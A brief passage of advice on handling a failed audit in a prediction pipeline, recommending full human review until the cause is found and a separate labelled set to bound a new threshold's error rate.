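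When an audit indicates a problem, the user should send all predictions to reviewers until the cause is clear. The user can then use the labels from that period to choose a new threshold, but needs a separate set of labelled items to bound that threshold's error rate before leaving any predictions unchecked again.
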